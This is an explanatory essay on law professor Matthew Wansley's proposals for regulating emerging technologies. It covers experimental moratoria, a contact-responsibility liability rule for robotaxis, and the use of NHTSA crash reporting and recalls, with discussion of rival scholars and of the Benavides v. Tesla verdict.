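# Matthew Wansley on regulating risky new technologies, and what his approach means for AI

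## Why Wansley thinks agencies regulate new technologies too late

Matthew Wansley is an American law professor who writes about start-ups and the regulation of automated driving. He was a fellow at Harvard Law School from 2013 to 2016, then spent three years as general counsel of nuTonomy, a self-driving car company, and joined the faculty of Cardozo School of Law in New York in 2019. His thinking on technologies whose dangers nobody yet understands starts with an article from his Harvard years.

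The law can deal with a risky product before or after it does harm. Ex ante regulation binds a firm beforehand, through safety standards, permits or bans. Licensing is a form of ex ante regulation that requires a firm to get official approval before it builds, sells or uses the product. Tort liability works afterwards, when an injured person sues for compensation. Under a negligence rule, that person must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability the defendant pays no matter how careful it was. Mandatory disclosure is a legal duty to report information, such as details of crashes, to a regulator or the public. It can support both regulation and lawsuits, because regulators and courts need to know what happened.

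In the United States, federal agencies write most of the safety rules that apply before harm occurs. In *Regulation of Emerging Risks*, Wansley (2016) asked why three of these agencies had failed to regulate a new technology in their field. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had left fracking, which releases oil and gas by cracking rock with pressurized liquid, mostly unregulated. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no e-cigarette rule in force, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had no rule for autonomous vehicles. Wansley argues that rulemaking procedure requires agencies to support a rule with facts that don't exist while a technology is new. By the time those facts are available, the industry can often block the rule.

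### The information hurdles

An agency normally issues a rule through "notice and comment". It publishes a proposal, invites the public to respond, and issues the final rule with a short statement of its reasons. Courts have expanded that short statement into a reasoned explanation that must answer every material comment. A firm that wants no rule can flood the agency with objections, knowing that each unanswered one may help it in court. An agency that doesn't know whether fracking contaminates groundwater has no good reply to a company that denies that it does.

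The agency must also show that the benefits of a significant rule justify its costs, and a White House office checks the figures. For a new technology, the estimates of both benefits and costs would be guesses, and Wansley thinks the office would be right to distrust them.

Wansley's last explanation is judicial review. Courts can strike down a rule as "arbitrary" or "capricious", so cautious agencies avoid rules they cannot document exhaustively. In 2015, for example, the Interior Department issued a rule that would have made companies disclose the chemicals they used for fracking on federal and tribal land. A federal judge in Wyoming suspended it, stressing that there was no confirmed case of fracking contaminating groundwater. The department needed evidence of the risk to justify a rule that would have produced some of the relevant information.

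Wansley claims only that these hurdles push agencies to wait when a technology is new. He takes no position on whether the hurdles are worth having for ordinary rules.

### What happens while agencies wait

Waiting gives an agency time to learn more, which is likely to lead to a better rule. But the politics change in the meantime, a process Wansley calls entrenchment. A small group whose members each have a lot at stake tends to out-lobby a large public whose members each have little. A very young industry doesn't yet have this advantage, because it may consist of start-ups with no lobbyists or trade association.

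Fracking is another example of this pattern. The breakthrough came in 1998, when George Mitchell, an independent gas producer, found the right combination of techniques in a Texas shale field. Wansley thinks the best time for strict regulation was around 2000, when shale still supplied only 2% of the natural gas produced in the United States. In 2005 Congress exempted most fracking from a permit scheme meant to protect drinking water. According to the campaign group Common Cause, oil and gas firms involved in fracking spent $29.1 million on lobbying in 2001 and $110.2 million in 2010. By then, whole local economies depended on drilling.

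E-cigarettes followed the same pattern, but faster. Small independent companies dominated the market until 2012, when the tobacco firm Lorillard bought the brand blu for $135 million. Within about three years, the other big tobacco companies had bought or launched e-cigarette brands too. But the example fits Wansley's theory less well than fracking does. The FDA acted early, blocking a shipment in 2009 because it considered e-cigarettes unapproved drug devices. A federal appeals court rejected that argument, and the agency did not propose a rule under a different statute until April 2014. So by Wansley's own account, part of the delay came from a dispute over legal authority. He admits that he cannot prove his general claims in the abstract and can only offer cases, and he calls the evidence from autonomous vehicles merely suggestive.

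Habits can also entrench a technology. Wansley imagines that mobile phones turned out to cause cancer (he notes there is no evidence that they do). Government could probably have restricted them in the early 1990s, when few people owned one, but today the public would resist even if the industry stayed silent. He is uneasy about using law to prevent this kind of entrenchment, because in a democracy a technology's popularity is a reason to leave it alone. He defends doing so only where later opinion would be distorted in a predictable way, for instance because people discount evidence that an earlier choice was a mistake, or because a technology becomes a marker of political identity. He cites an experiment on nanotechnology in which people who knew almost nothing about it did not divide along cultural lines. Among those who read two paragraphs on its risks and benefits, 86% of people with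 a hierarchical and individualist outlook thought the benefits outweighed the risks, compared with 23% of those with an egalitarian or communitarian one.

The third distortion, "reverse" entrenchment, matters most for self-driving cars. It occurs when one vivid early accident turns the public against a technology whose benefits exceed its risks. People judge how likely a danger is partly by how easily they can think of an example, and alarm spreads from person to person. The market offers little protection, because the most careless firm can turn the public against the careful ones too. On this argument, even people who want the technology to succeed have a reason to want early controls.

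### The experimentalist model

Wansley rejects the precautionary approach, which would ban a new technology until somebody proves it safe. This approach gives no clear answer when a technology removes some dangers and adds others. For example, fracking may contaminate groundwater, but the gas it produces replaces coal, which emits more carbon. Banning everything with a possible risk would avoid this problem, but a society that did so might never have had antibiotics or air travel.

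Nor does he trust the states to find the best rule by each trying their own. Firms can move to the most permissive state and build up their strength there, so they need to win only once. And because each state picks its rules for its own reasons, comparing the results doesn't reveal what the rules caused. (He also doubts that tort suits can do the job alone.)

His own proposal, the experimentalist model, would need a new statute and has four steps.

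1. The agency shows that a technology plausibly creates a significant risk to health, safety or the environment. "Plausibly" means that the theory of harm is consistent with existing science. The agency needn't produce even one study showing the harm, but the supposed dangers of fluoridated water would fail the test because extensive research contradicts them.
2. After consulting the affected parties, the agency organizes randomized experiments with the technology and with possible ways of making it safer.
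3. Where necessary, it imposes a moratorium, a temporary ban or limit on use outside the experiment. This keeps the experiment clean, protects the public and stops the industry from growing too strong to regulate. Wansley wants agencies to choose the least restrictive limit that will do the job.
4. Courts review only the perimeter: whether the risk is plausible and significant, and whether the agency has kept the experiment and the moratorium within proper limits of time and scope. They leave the design of the experiment alone.

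Wansley applies this to fracking as it stood in the early 2000s. Companies would have entered their proposed drilling sites in a lottery run by the EPA. They could have drilled freely at some sites, drilled only with a particular safety measure at others, and not drilled at the rest, where the agency would still have monitored the water. If contamination turned up significantly more often at the drilled sites, the industry could not have blamed it on local conditions. Companies would also have had a reason to enter many sites, since each entry was another chance to drill.

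When the experiment ends, the agency must either lift the moratorium or start an ordinary rulemaking, with the usual hurdles. It could keep the moratorium in place while it writes the permanent rule.

Wansley didn't expect Congress to pass such a statute, so he looked for substitutes in existing law. One is the interim final rule, which takes effect immediately, with the agency inviting comments afterwards. Agencies issued 15% of major rules this way between 2003 and 2010. But an agency needs "good cause" to skip the normal procedure, and courts read that exception narrowly, accepting it for such things as a series of helicopter accidents. Wansley finds it hard to imagine a judge accepting that an agency must hurry because the industry will soon have lobbyists. The other substitute is negotiated rulemaking, in which the agency and the interested parties draft a rule by consensus. The draft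 still goes through notice and comment, and Wansley acknowledges evidence that negotiation saves no time overall. He still thought it promising for autonomous vehicles, where a few sophisticated companies broadly shared the regulator's goal.

### His self-driving example

Wansley recognized that autonomous vehicles don't fit the model well. He saw no single factual question like the one about groundwater, and thought a randomized experiment might be unnecessary. Instead, he thought regulators should watch the technology closely enough to step in quickly if an unforeseen danger appeared (his later work relies on monitoring and recalls). He worried most about reverse entrenchment. More than 32,000 Americans had died in collisions in 2014, and a common estimate attributed about 93% of crashes to driver error, so a backlash that delayed the technology could lead to many deaths.

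Wansley was troubled by the systems NHTSA then classed as Level 3, which drive the car in certain conditions but need a human to take over when the conditions change. Drivers who rely on them may lose their skills or stop paying attention. Google had tested such cars without a crash, but its engineers concluded that a passenger who might be reading or asleep could not take over in an emergency, so they switched to fully autonomous cars limited to 25 miles an hour. Wansley suggested that the best strategy might be to bar firms from testing Level 3 systems on public roads.

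That was close to the opposite of official policy. NHTSA was urging states to require a licensed driver in the seat, ready to take control, and California already did so. The suggestion also departs from his own model, in which a moratorium accompanies an experiment and has a natural end. A ban on Level 3 testing would have no accompanying experiment, so it's unclear what would end it.

### The limits he set

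Wansley did not offer the model for every risk. Experiments add little where the science is settled, as with asbestos. For catastrophic risks, randomized experiments may be neither feasible nor ethical. Some harms take decades to appear, so a moratorium that waited for them would also last decades. Experiments also cannot answer questions of value. Nearly everyone agrees that obesity is a serious public health problem, but regulators would still have to decide how far to interfere with what people eat.

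A moratorium must also cover a clearly defined technology. Wansley calls "e-cigarettes" a neatly defined category and "biotechnology" too amorphous. "Nanotechnology" falls somewhere between, and he thinks courts should probably allow that category.

### Is rulemaking really so slow?

Legal scholars have argued since the early 1990s that federal rulemaking has "ossified", meaning that procedure has made it too slow and burdensome to use well. Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, checked this against the Interior Department's rules from 1950 to 1990. The average number of rules the department proposed and finished each year rose by more than half after 1975, although the thesis predicts that the stricter judicial review of the 1970s would have reduced it. The department also completed most of its rules within a year of proposing them. The Regulatory Review's *In Search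 of Slowness* (2012) cites similar evidence from an older study of 150 EPA rules, which found barely any link between White House review and the time a rule took.

Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, replied that Yackee and Yackee had started measuring too late, because agencies do much of the work before they publish a proposal. A study of 90 EPA rulemakings found that this earlier stage took about four years, compared with a year and a half for the stage after it. At the same ratio, a rule that appeared to take two years actually took more than seven. Pierce added that most rules are routine and nobody thinks those have ossified. He saw the problem in the hundred or so high-stakes rules issued each year, but conceded that no one had studied those systematically. Yackee and Yackee (2024), in *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states*, still say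 that researchers have rarely tested the ossification claim.

The two sides mostly agree about car safety. Pierce notes that NHTSA took almost twenty years to issue a rule on one well-known hazard, and Yackee and Yackee list the agency's vehicle regulation among the possible exceptions to their finding. Wansley cites both articles and says his argument holds either way, because it depends on agencies lacking facts, not on a general slowdown in rulemaking. That seems right, but it also means the Interior Department data can do little to confirm or refute his argument, because a count of the rules an agency proposed can't identify the ones it never proposed for lack of evidence. His argument therefore depends on a few histories, and he chose technologies that regulators had largely left alone.

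If Pierce is right, Wansley's model also has a problem. Wansley would let an agency keep its moratorium during the rulemaking that follows an experiment, and he intends this extension to be brief. The experiment would shorten the preparatory work, but a contested rule could still take years, and the moratorium would stay in place throughout.

### Who would use the moratorium power

Established companies might capture the agency and use a moratorium to shut out new rivals. Wansley replies that incumbents also have a reason to let a new market grow, since they can buy their way into it, as the tobacco companies did with e-cigarettes. He grants that this happened without a moratorium power in place, and that nobody can know what would have happened with one. That is a large concession, because an incumbent able to freeze a start-up's business might well do so first and buy the company cheaply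 later. His proposal for self-driving cars has a similar problem, because he expected that Google might support federal rules partly to gain an advantage over the carmakers.

*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues against early lawmaking more broadly, including laws on generative AI. Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, describes a cycle, repeated from the printing press to ChatGPT, in which people marvel at an invention, then fear it, then legislate. He argues that lawmakers cannot gather the scattered, fast-changing knowledge they would need to write good rules, that large technology companies shape the rules that emerge, and that slow procedure keeps agencies from updating them. He would have judges adapt existing general law, such as tort, contract and criminal law, case by case. He thinks new law for new technology should be rare, modest and general.

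Wansley shares many of Dickinson's premises. Both think regulators know too little at the start and that organized industries bend the rules, and both worry about public panic. But Dickinson thinks a premature rule is the harder mistake to undo, because it locks in early designs and protects the incumbents who can comply with it, while Wansley thinks a missed opportunity is harder to undo, because afterward even a well-supported rule cannot pass. Wansley's model partly addresses the complaint about ignorance, since it is designed to produce the missing knowledge and the agency must justify any permanent rule in the ordinary way. It does less to address the worry that a moratorium will kill useful products while the agency learns.

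Dickinson's alternative has a weakness too, because it relies heavily on tort law. In 2016, Wansley doubted whether a lawsuit could do much about a harm nobody had foreseen, especially if the company responsible had gone bankrupt before its victims could sue.

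## Tort liability and the rule of contact responsibility

In 2016 Wansley called reliance on tort law the "Common Law model". Under this model, firms innovate freely until somebody proves that a regulation is worth its costs, and people harmed in the meantime can sue.

Wansley thought the harm from a new technology could be diffuse, latent or unforeseen. A harm that costs each of a million people a few dollars gives none of them much reason to sue. Someone who falls ill twenty years after drilling began nearby will struggle to prove which company caused it. Unforeseen harm is a problem because a defendant is negligent only if it failed to guard against dangers that a reasonable firm would have foreseen.

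A plaintiff who wins may still collect nothing, because start-ups are often judgment-proof, meaning they cannot pay the damages a court would award. A company with $5 million in assets loses no more from a $500 million verdict than from a $5 million one, so the prospect of the larger verdict doesn't make it more careful. Liability insurance normally helps, since the insurer can pay the victims and charge careless firms more. But insurers use past claims to price a risk, and there are hardly any for a new technology.

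Tort also gives regulators few of the facts they lack. Lawsuits and market experience produce scattered cases, with no comparison group to show what would have happened otherwise. Wansley objected that the Common Law model does not include controlled experiments and that it gives an industry time to entrench itself.

### Crashes that other drivers start

Five years later, Wansley proposed his own liability rule in *The End of Accidents* (2021). The paper argues from real-world driving data that the most advanced automated vehicles rarely cause crashes but often fail to avoid preventable crashes that other road users cause. For example, if a human driver runs a red light and hits an automated car that has the right of way, the automated car might still have been able to brake in time.

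Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's self-driving project, had released figures of this kind. Its vehicles had driven more than 6.1 million miles in automated mode around Phoenix, Arizona, nearly all of them in 2019 with a trained operator behind the wheel. Waymo counted 47 contacts, or about one per 130,000 miles. The count includes contacts that Waymo predicted by simulating what would have happened if the operator had not taken over, so fewer than 47 actually occurred. That is enough driving to learn how minor crashes happen, but not to learn much about fatal ones, because there is only a little more than one death per 100 million miles on American roads.

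Under existing law, a company may pay little or nothing for a crash that someone else started. Most states have a comparative negligence defense, which reduces an injured person's damages by that person's share of the fault. In many of them, a person who was mostly at fault recovers nothing. A growing number of scholars wanted to make it easier to hold automated-vehicle companies liable, but Wansley found that their proposals either ignored this defense or kept some form of it. He argues that companies will not invest in technology to prevent crashes they aren't liable for.

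### What the company would pay for

Wansley proposes a rule of contact responsibility, under which an automated-vehicle company would pay for every crash in which its vehicle touches another vehicle, a person or property, regardless of fault or cause. Even a driver who ran a red light and hit a robotaxi could recover in full from the robotaxi company.

The company could no longer argue that it took reasonable care, that someone else caused the crash, or that the injured person was careless. It could presumably still dispute whether its vehicle made contact and how large the losses were. If a robotaxi braked sharply and two cars behind it hit each other, there would be no contact with the robotaxi, so ordinary tort law would presumably decide who pays.

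Deliberate collisions are a harder case, because without an exception for them, people could make money by driving into robotaxis. An exception would fit the rule's purpose, though this is an inference from Wansley's reasoning. He wants companies to treat crashes as engineering problems, but the police can deal with fraud more cheaply than engineers can.

To see how the incentives change, suppose human drivers start 100 crashes with a company's vehicles. Each crash costs other people $50,000, for a total of $5 million, and a software fix would prevent all 100.

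| Who bears the cost of the crashes | Company owes without the fix | If the fix costs $2 million | If the fix costs $8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, with all the fault on the human drivers | $0 | Company skips it | Company skips it |
| Negligence, with a third of the fault on the company | About $1.7 million | Company skips it | Company skips it |
| Contact responsibility | $5 million | Company installs it | Company skips it |

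If the human drivers bear all the fault, the company gains nothing by spending $2 million to fix its software. It skips the fix, and other people lose $5 million that the fix would have saved. Under contact responsibility, the company would have to pay that $5 million itself, so it installs the fix and saves a net $3 million. If the fix instead costs $8 million, it costs more than the damage it prevents, and the company rightly skips it under every rule. Contact responsibility then makes nobody safer and only changes who bears the $5 million.

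A court could also hold that a reasonable company would have spent $2 million to prevent $5 million in harm, and assign the company part of the blame. But the fix would save the company money only if its share of the blame exceeded 40%. The court would need to know that the fix was possible and what it would have cost, and the company's own engineers are best placed to know that.

Recent crashes show why this is hard to establish from outside. After a Waymo vehicle struck a child near a school, the company said the child had suddenly come out from behind a tall SUV. Zoox, another robotaxi company, said contact was unavoidable when a parked driver opened a door into its robotaxi's path in January 2026. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Koopman questions such claims. Under contact responsibility, no court would need to settle them, because the company would pay either way. The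 company would also have its own reasons to find out whether better software could have helped.

The drawback is that the company also pays for crashes that no software could prevent. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* points out that human drivers keep hitting stationary Waymos. A taxi company whose parked cab was hit would owe nothing. The Reason Foundation's *Missouri should not create special liability rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026) argues that singling out these vehicles is unnecessary for safety. The best answer is probably that a software company can correct an error across its whole fleet at once, which a taxi company cannot do with its drivers. That justifies making it pay for preventable crashes. Making it pay when its car was stationary is harder to defend, except as a way to keep arguments about preventability out of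 court.

### Rival rules

Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, argued in 2017 for combining state tort law, insurance and federal safety regulation. Under his approach, a company that had tested its vehicle adequately and warned buyers of the remaining risk would generally not be liable when a properly working vehicle crashed. This gives companies more certainty than contact responsibility does, and a strong reason to test before launch. But once a company had met the standard, making the $2 million fix would not reduce its liability.

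In 2014 David Vladeck of Georgetown University proposed strict liability for driverless-car crashes that nobody can trace to a particular party's fault. His rule would do little about the crashes that mainly concern Wansley, in which a human driver clearly made the mistake.

Abraham and Rabin (2019), in *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents*, proposed a larger change, a new system that would eventually make manufacturers responsible for accidents and replace both driver negligence and product defect claims. A summary of their plan, Bloomberg Law's *Driverless Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents*, compares it to the agreement that labor and management reached a century ago on workers' compensation, in which employees gave up most lawsuits against their employers in return for payment without proof of fault. Like Wansley's plan, theirs makes the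 manufacturer pay without a search for fault. The main difference is timing, since Abraham and Rabin expect a long transition in which the law still focuses on drivers. Contact responsibility is most useful during that transition, because that is when automated cars most often encounter human mistakes.

The economist Steven Shavell considered a later stage, when all cars drive themselves. In his model, in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, ordinary strict manufacturer liability would tend to leave accident risks where they would be with no liability. For example, if two similar cars collide and there is no liability, the people in each car bear their own losses, or half the total. If each manufacturer pays for the losses in the other car, each side still bears half. Shavell proposed that manufacturers pay damages to the state, so that each could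 face the full loss.

The same problem could affect contact responsibility when two companies' robotaxis collide. Because both vehicles made contact, the companies would have to split the cost of the crash, and neither would pay all of it. The rule therefore works best while most crashes involve only one automated vehicle, and it may need changing if most vehicles on the road become automated.

### Would human drivers take less care?

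A driver who knows that the robotaxi company will pay for any collision has less to lose by cutting in front of a robotaxi. Robotaxis are easy to recognize, so drivers could behave worse around them than around other cars.

But drivers would still risk injury and traffic fines, and they would still be liable for hitting anyone else. Insurance already covers much of what careless drivers owe, so the threat of a lawsuit may not restrain them much today. In the invented example with the $2 million fix, contact responsibility prevents $5 million in damage, for a net gain of $3 million. The rule would still produce a net benefit unless it led drivers to cause more than 60 extra crashes of the same size that the fix couldn't prevent. Nobody knows how drivers would respond. If they did become more reckless, Shavell's idea suggests making the careless driver pay a penalty to the state while the company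 still paid in full, so both would have a reason to prevent the crash.

### Would safer cars arrive more slowly?

This is probably the more serious objection. Changing Lanes' *Robotaxi Companies Must Always Pay* traces it to a 2012 article by Gary Marchant and Rachel Lindor, who warned that strict manufacturer liability could make automated vehicles uninsurable for smaller operators. That would protect incumbents and delay a useful technology. The possible harm from delay has become clearer since then. The newsletter cites Waymo's report that its cars had 92% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same cities, over 170.7 million driverless miles through December 2025.

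Changing Lanes, which proposes that states make full liability a condition of a self-driving permit, gives two replies. In 1993 it was widely believed that systems such as adaptive cruise control would be uninsurable unless legislators limited tort liability, but carmakers introduced them anyway over the next 25 years. Small firms may also find it easier to insure against a fixed duty to pay than against the chance of an enormous jury verdict.

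At Waymo's early rate of one contact per 130,000 miles, paying an average of $10,000 per contact (an assumed figure) would cost about 8 cents a mile. A company running a taxi service could probably afford that, but a start-up might not survive a catastrophic crash that happened before it had driven enough miles to spread the cost.

An article from the Cato Institute suggests that liability could speed up deployment. If every carmaker paid for the accidents its cars were in, fully driverless cars that crashed less would become cheaper to buy than conventional ones. That argument doesn't apply to Wansley's rule of contact responsibility, which covers only automated vehicles. If a careless driver hit a robotaxi, the robotaxi company would pay for the crash, but a conventional taxi company would owe nothing for the same crash. So the rule gives companies a reason to make automated cars safer,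 but it also makes those cars more expensive compared with human drivers, who may be more dangerous. Whether the rule saves lives overall depends on which effect is larger, and there isn't enough crash data to tell.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

A recent case against Tesla shows how much existing law can do. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. According to Electrek, he dropped his phone and bent down to get it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured Dillon Angulo. Quimbee's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* notes that Autopilot had detected both the stop sign and the SUV.

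Carmakers say that a driver who has to supervise such a system is fully responsible when it fails. *Litigating Partial Autonomy* (Robertson 2024) argued that this was probably wrong even under current product liability law, partly because carmakers' marketing encouraged drivers to trust the technology. In August 2025 the jury reached a similar result, putting 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was about $42.5 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million.

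The trial judge upheld the judgment in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the federal Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. The appeal was still pending in July, when business and legal groups filed briefs supporting the company. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) asked the court to reject what it called a new duty to adopt non-standard safety features. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the punitive award has no legal basis because the jury put most of the blame on the driver.

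The verdict weakens Wansley's argument a little, because the driver's carelessness did not free Tesla from all liability. It also illustrates his point about partial fault. Without the punitive damages, Tesla would pay only a third of the compensation, as in the second row of the example. Contact responsibility would not have applied, because it covers automated vehicles and Autopilot required a human to keep driving. Under a similar rule that did apply, Tesla would have owed the full $129 million in compensation. That is about three times its share of the compensation under the verdict, but only about half of what it owes with punitive damages. The plaintiffs also had to wait more than six years for a verdict.

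### How the two positions fit together

Wansley doubted tort law in 2016 but built a proposal on it in 2021. The most plausible reason, by inference, is that car crashes lack most of the features that worried him. The harm from a crash is immediate, and it is easy to see which vehicles touched. Contact responsibility ignores fault, so it doesn't matter whether anyone could have foreseen the failure. It would also make insurers' work easier, because they could count contacts without predicting how juries would divide the blame.

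A judgment-proof start-up, one that can't pay for a serious crash, would still have too little reason to prevent one under any liability rule, so contact responsibility would probably need to be combined with an insurance requirement. Some states already set higher insurance minimums for companies developing automated vehicles than for ordinary owners.

Wansley still supports early regulation. In *Regulating Robotaxis*, Smith and Wansley (2026) rely on his entrenchment argument, saying that automated driving is not yet politically entrenched, partly because companies have so far deployed it only in fleets. Their proposals address congestion, pollution, privacy and monopoly, which a rule about crashes would barely affect.

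Contact responsibility also does little about reverse entrenchment, because a company whose crash set off a public backlash would pay the victims but not the careful companies that lost business. The rule gives each company a reason to learn why its vehicles crash, but no reason to share what it learns with regulators or competitors.

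## Crash data, recalls and the capacity of regulators

Since 2021 NHTSA has ordered companies to file crash reports to try to learn what they know about their crashes, and it has used the reports to press for recalls. In *Regulating Driving Automation Safety*, Wansley (2024) calls this strategy experimental and argues that it could become effective regulation if the agency went further. The article covers all driving automation systems, the hardware and software that do part or all of the driving, from driver assistance to driverless operation.

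### Why NHTSA relied on recalls

A conventional safety standard describes a test that a laboratory can repeat. Wansley thinks such tests are inadequate for driving automation because they show only how the technology performs in a controlled environment. The danger comes from edge cases, unusual situations that nobody thought to test. Smith and Wansley mention a robotaxi that fell into a construction pit and another that made an illegal U-turn at a sobriety checkpoint.

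Standards also take a long time to write. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Agile Regulation for Auto Safety and Innovation* points out that a standard requires fairly mature technology with consistent, measurable performance, while developers can sometimes update software within days. The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* notes that regulators designed the existing standards around human drivers and that NHTSA had finalized only one rule on automated vehicles.

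NHTSA said in 2016 that it planned to regulate mainly through recalls. A recall is a manufacturer's legally required remedy for a safety defect, and for software it can be an update sent remotely. According to Smith and Wansley, NHTSA usually opens an investigation, exchanges data with the company and negotiates over the remedy. The company then declares a defect and changes its software. None of this requires the notice-and-comment procedure that Wansley blamed in 2016 for regulatory delay.

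### What Wansley would add

Wansley's first measure is to require all new vehicles to have telematics, a data link that can send safety data and receive software updates. This would fix a basic weakness in crash reporting. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the maker of a car with driver assistance may never hear about a crash unless the owner gets in touch. In the first data NHTSA published, in June 2022, Tesla accounted for 273 of the driver-assistance crashes, or 69.6%. But Tesla's cars send crash data automatically, which Streetsblog USA (2022) noted could have skewed the figures. Unless all cars have telematics, a company can look the most dangerous because it learns about more of its crashes than other companies do.

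The second measure is universal crash reporting. NHTSA's current order covers only crashes in which the automation was on at some point in the 30 seconds before impact. If universal reporting also covered crashes of conventionally driven cars, as the word "universal" suggests, regulators could compare them with crashes involving automation.

Under the third measure, NHTSA would use recalls to make developers restrict where an unreasonably risky system operates until they have safer code.

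To see how the measures fit together, suppose a carmaker has sold 200,000 cars that can drive themselves on highways, and the software sometimes fails to recognize the barriers around roadworks at night. In March one of the cars hits a barrier and its airbags open. The car transmits its speed, its location and the fact that the software was driving, and the carmaker files a report within five days. One crash is little evidence of a defect, but by May there have been four, all at roadworks at night. NHTSA compares them with reports of crashes by human drivers of the same model and finds that the software hits such barriers five times as often per mile.

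NHTSA opens an investigation. The carmaker's engineers find the fault but need six months to fix it. Without a restriction, the software could keep driving through roadworks all that time. Under Wansley's approach, the carmaker sends an update in June that prevents the software from driving on highways at night, though owners can still drive themselves. In December the carmaker finishes the new code, shows NHTSA its test results and sends a second update that lifts the restriction.

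Lifting the restriction is the hardest step to get right. If tests could not reveal the original fault, they may not prove that the new code has removed it. NHTSA could let the software return in a few states first and compare crash rates there with those elsewhere. This would resemble the controlled comparisons Wansley wanted in 2016, though it isn't one of his three measures.

### What changed after 2016

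The experimentalist model would have let an agency restrict a technology because of a plausible and significant risk, and then test it. The 2024 approach lets companies deploy first and restricts them when the evidence shows an unreasonable risk. That puts more of the burden on the agency, and people may be hurt before a pattern emerges.

The shift is smaller than it looks, because in 2016 Wansley already preferred close monitoring of self-driving cars to a randomized experiment. In the later article, he works out how to do that monitoring. In both, he treats the lack of facts as the main problem and proposes temporary restrictions instead of a permanent ban. He still thinks delay can be deadly. More than 40,000 people die in American motor vehicle crashes each year, and he believes careful deployment could prevent many of those deaths.

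But his own theory of entrenchment suggests a weakness in the new approach. In the roadworks example, 200,000 people have already paid for the system by the time NHTSA wants to restrict it. They may complain to Congress, and the carmaker has a strong incentive to encourage them. A restriction imposed before the cars went on sale would have met less resistance.

### What the crash reports leave out

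NHTSA narrowed its reporting order in 2025. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) took effect on June 16 of that year.

| | 2021 order | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for serious crashes | One day | Five days |
| Driver-assistance crash with a tow-away but no other serious outcome | Reportable | Not reportable |
| Minor crash of an automated vehicle | Reportable every month | Reportable if damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the vehicle hit something or was the only one involved |
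| Month with no crashes | Company still files a report | No report |

A crash counts as serious here if it kills someone, sends someone to a hospital or sets off an airbag, or if a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user. For automated vehicles, a crash also counts if a vehicle has to be towed away. Companies that fail to report face fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

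The $1,000 threshold mostly removes cases in which another driver bumped a stationary automated vehicle. NHTSA reasonably considers such reports less useful for finding defects. They matter more to Wansley, whose case for contact responsibility drew on Waymo's count of every contact, however minor. But the order is broader than contact responsibility in that it counts a vehicle as involved in a crash if its braking or steering contributed to a collision between others, even if nothing touched it.

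The lack of mileage figures is a more serious gap. A company with 50 crashes may be safer than one with 10 if it drove a hundred times as far. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) rejects requests to add mileage and near misses to the reporting requirements. The agency describes the order as an early-warning mechanism, not a way to compare companies, and says it can ask for mileage once it investigates. That is reasonable if the aim is to spot a cluster of similar crashes, but regulators usually need a crash rate to decide whether a risk is unreasonable or whether a restriction has worked.

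Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal challenged Tesla's safety claims in a June 2026 letter published by Markey's office (2026). Tesla executives had claimed that a car using its Full Self-Driving software, which still needs a human supervisor, was ten times safer than one driven by a person. The senators wrote that Tesla had compared crashes that set off airbags in its own cars with a federal count of crashes that led to a tow, which includes many milder ones. Tesla also counted a crash only if the software was on within five seconds of impact, compared with 30 seconds in NHTSA's order. The senators want companies to disclose mileage, fleet size and the methods behind their safety claims, and to report incidents such as blocking an ambulance.

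Even required reports can arrive late or reveal little. In *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (October 2025), NHTSA told Tesla that it was auditing the company's compliance because Tesla had reported numerous crashes several months or more after they happened. Companies can also ask NHTSA to withhold their description of a crash as confidential. The senators say that Tesla is the only company that does so routinely.

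NHTSA issued the order without writing a regulation, which made it quick to introduce, but a later administration could weaken it just as quickly. The current version lasts three years from April 2025, and the White House budget office must approve the data collection. NHTSA now plans to turn the order into a regulation, which would be harder to repeal but would have to go through the slow procedure that the agency had avoided.

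### Can the agency keep up?

NHTSA expects about 9,600 reports and updates a year from roughly 110 companies, or 26 a day. It defended dropping reports of minor crashes partly by arguing that this frees its resources for more severe ones. More than two million people are injured on American roads each year, so under Wansley's universal reporting, NHTSA could receive a hundred times as many reports as it does now once most cars had telematics, and software would have to sort most of them.

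After the sorting, someone must question the company. A threat to order a recall is weak if the agency lacks the engineers to dispute the developer's explanation. The three measures would give NHTSA more data and a stronger remedy, but would not by themselves add staff.

NHTSA acts on the reports. It says that the reports on driver assistance alone have informed numerous investigations, and it listed at least nine reports as evidence when it opened a 2025 investigation into traffic violations. This doesn't show that the reporting system has prevented crashes, which would require a comparison with what would have happened without it.

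### Two kinds of recall

Waymo's recalls are better evidence for NHTSA's strategy. The company issued recalls in 2024 after one of its vehicles hit a pickup truck that was being towed and another hit a telephone pole. It issued another in 2025 over collisions with gates and similar barriers. Waymo runs its own fleet, so it can install a correction without waiting for owners to act. But each of these recalls dealt with a fault that had already caused a crash, and correcting those faults doesn't reveal others that haven't caused one yet.

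Tesla's Autopilot recall was far larger, and its result was less clear. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars because Autopilot's controls did not do enough to stop drivers from misusing it. According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), Tesla had fixed 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 cars by January 2026, or 98.8%. Few recalls that require a garage visit could reach that rate.

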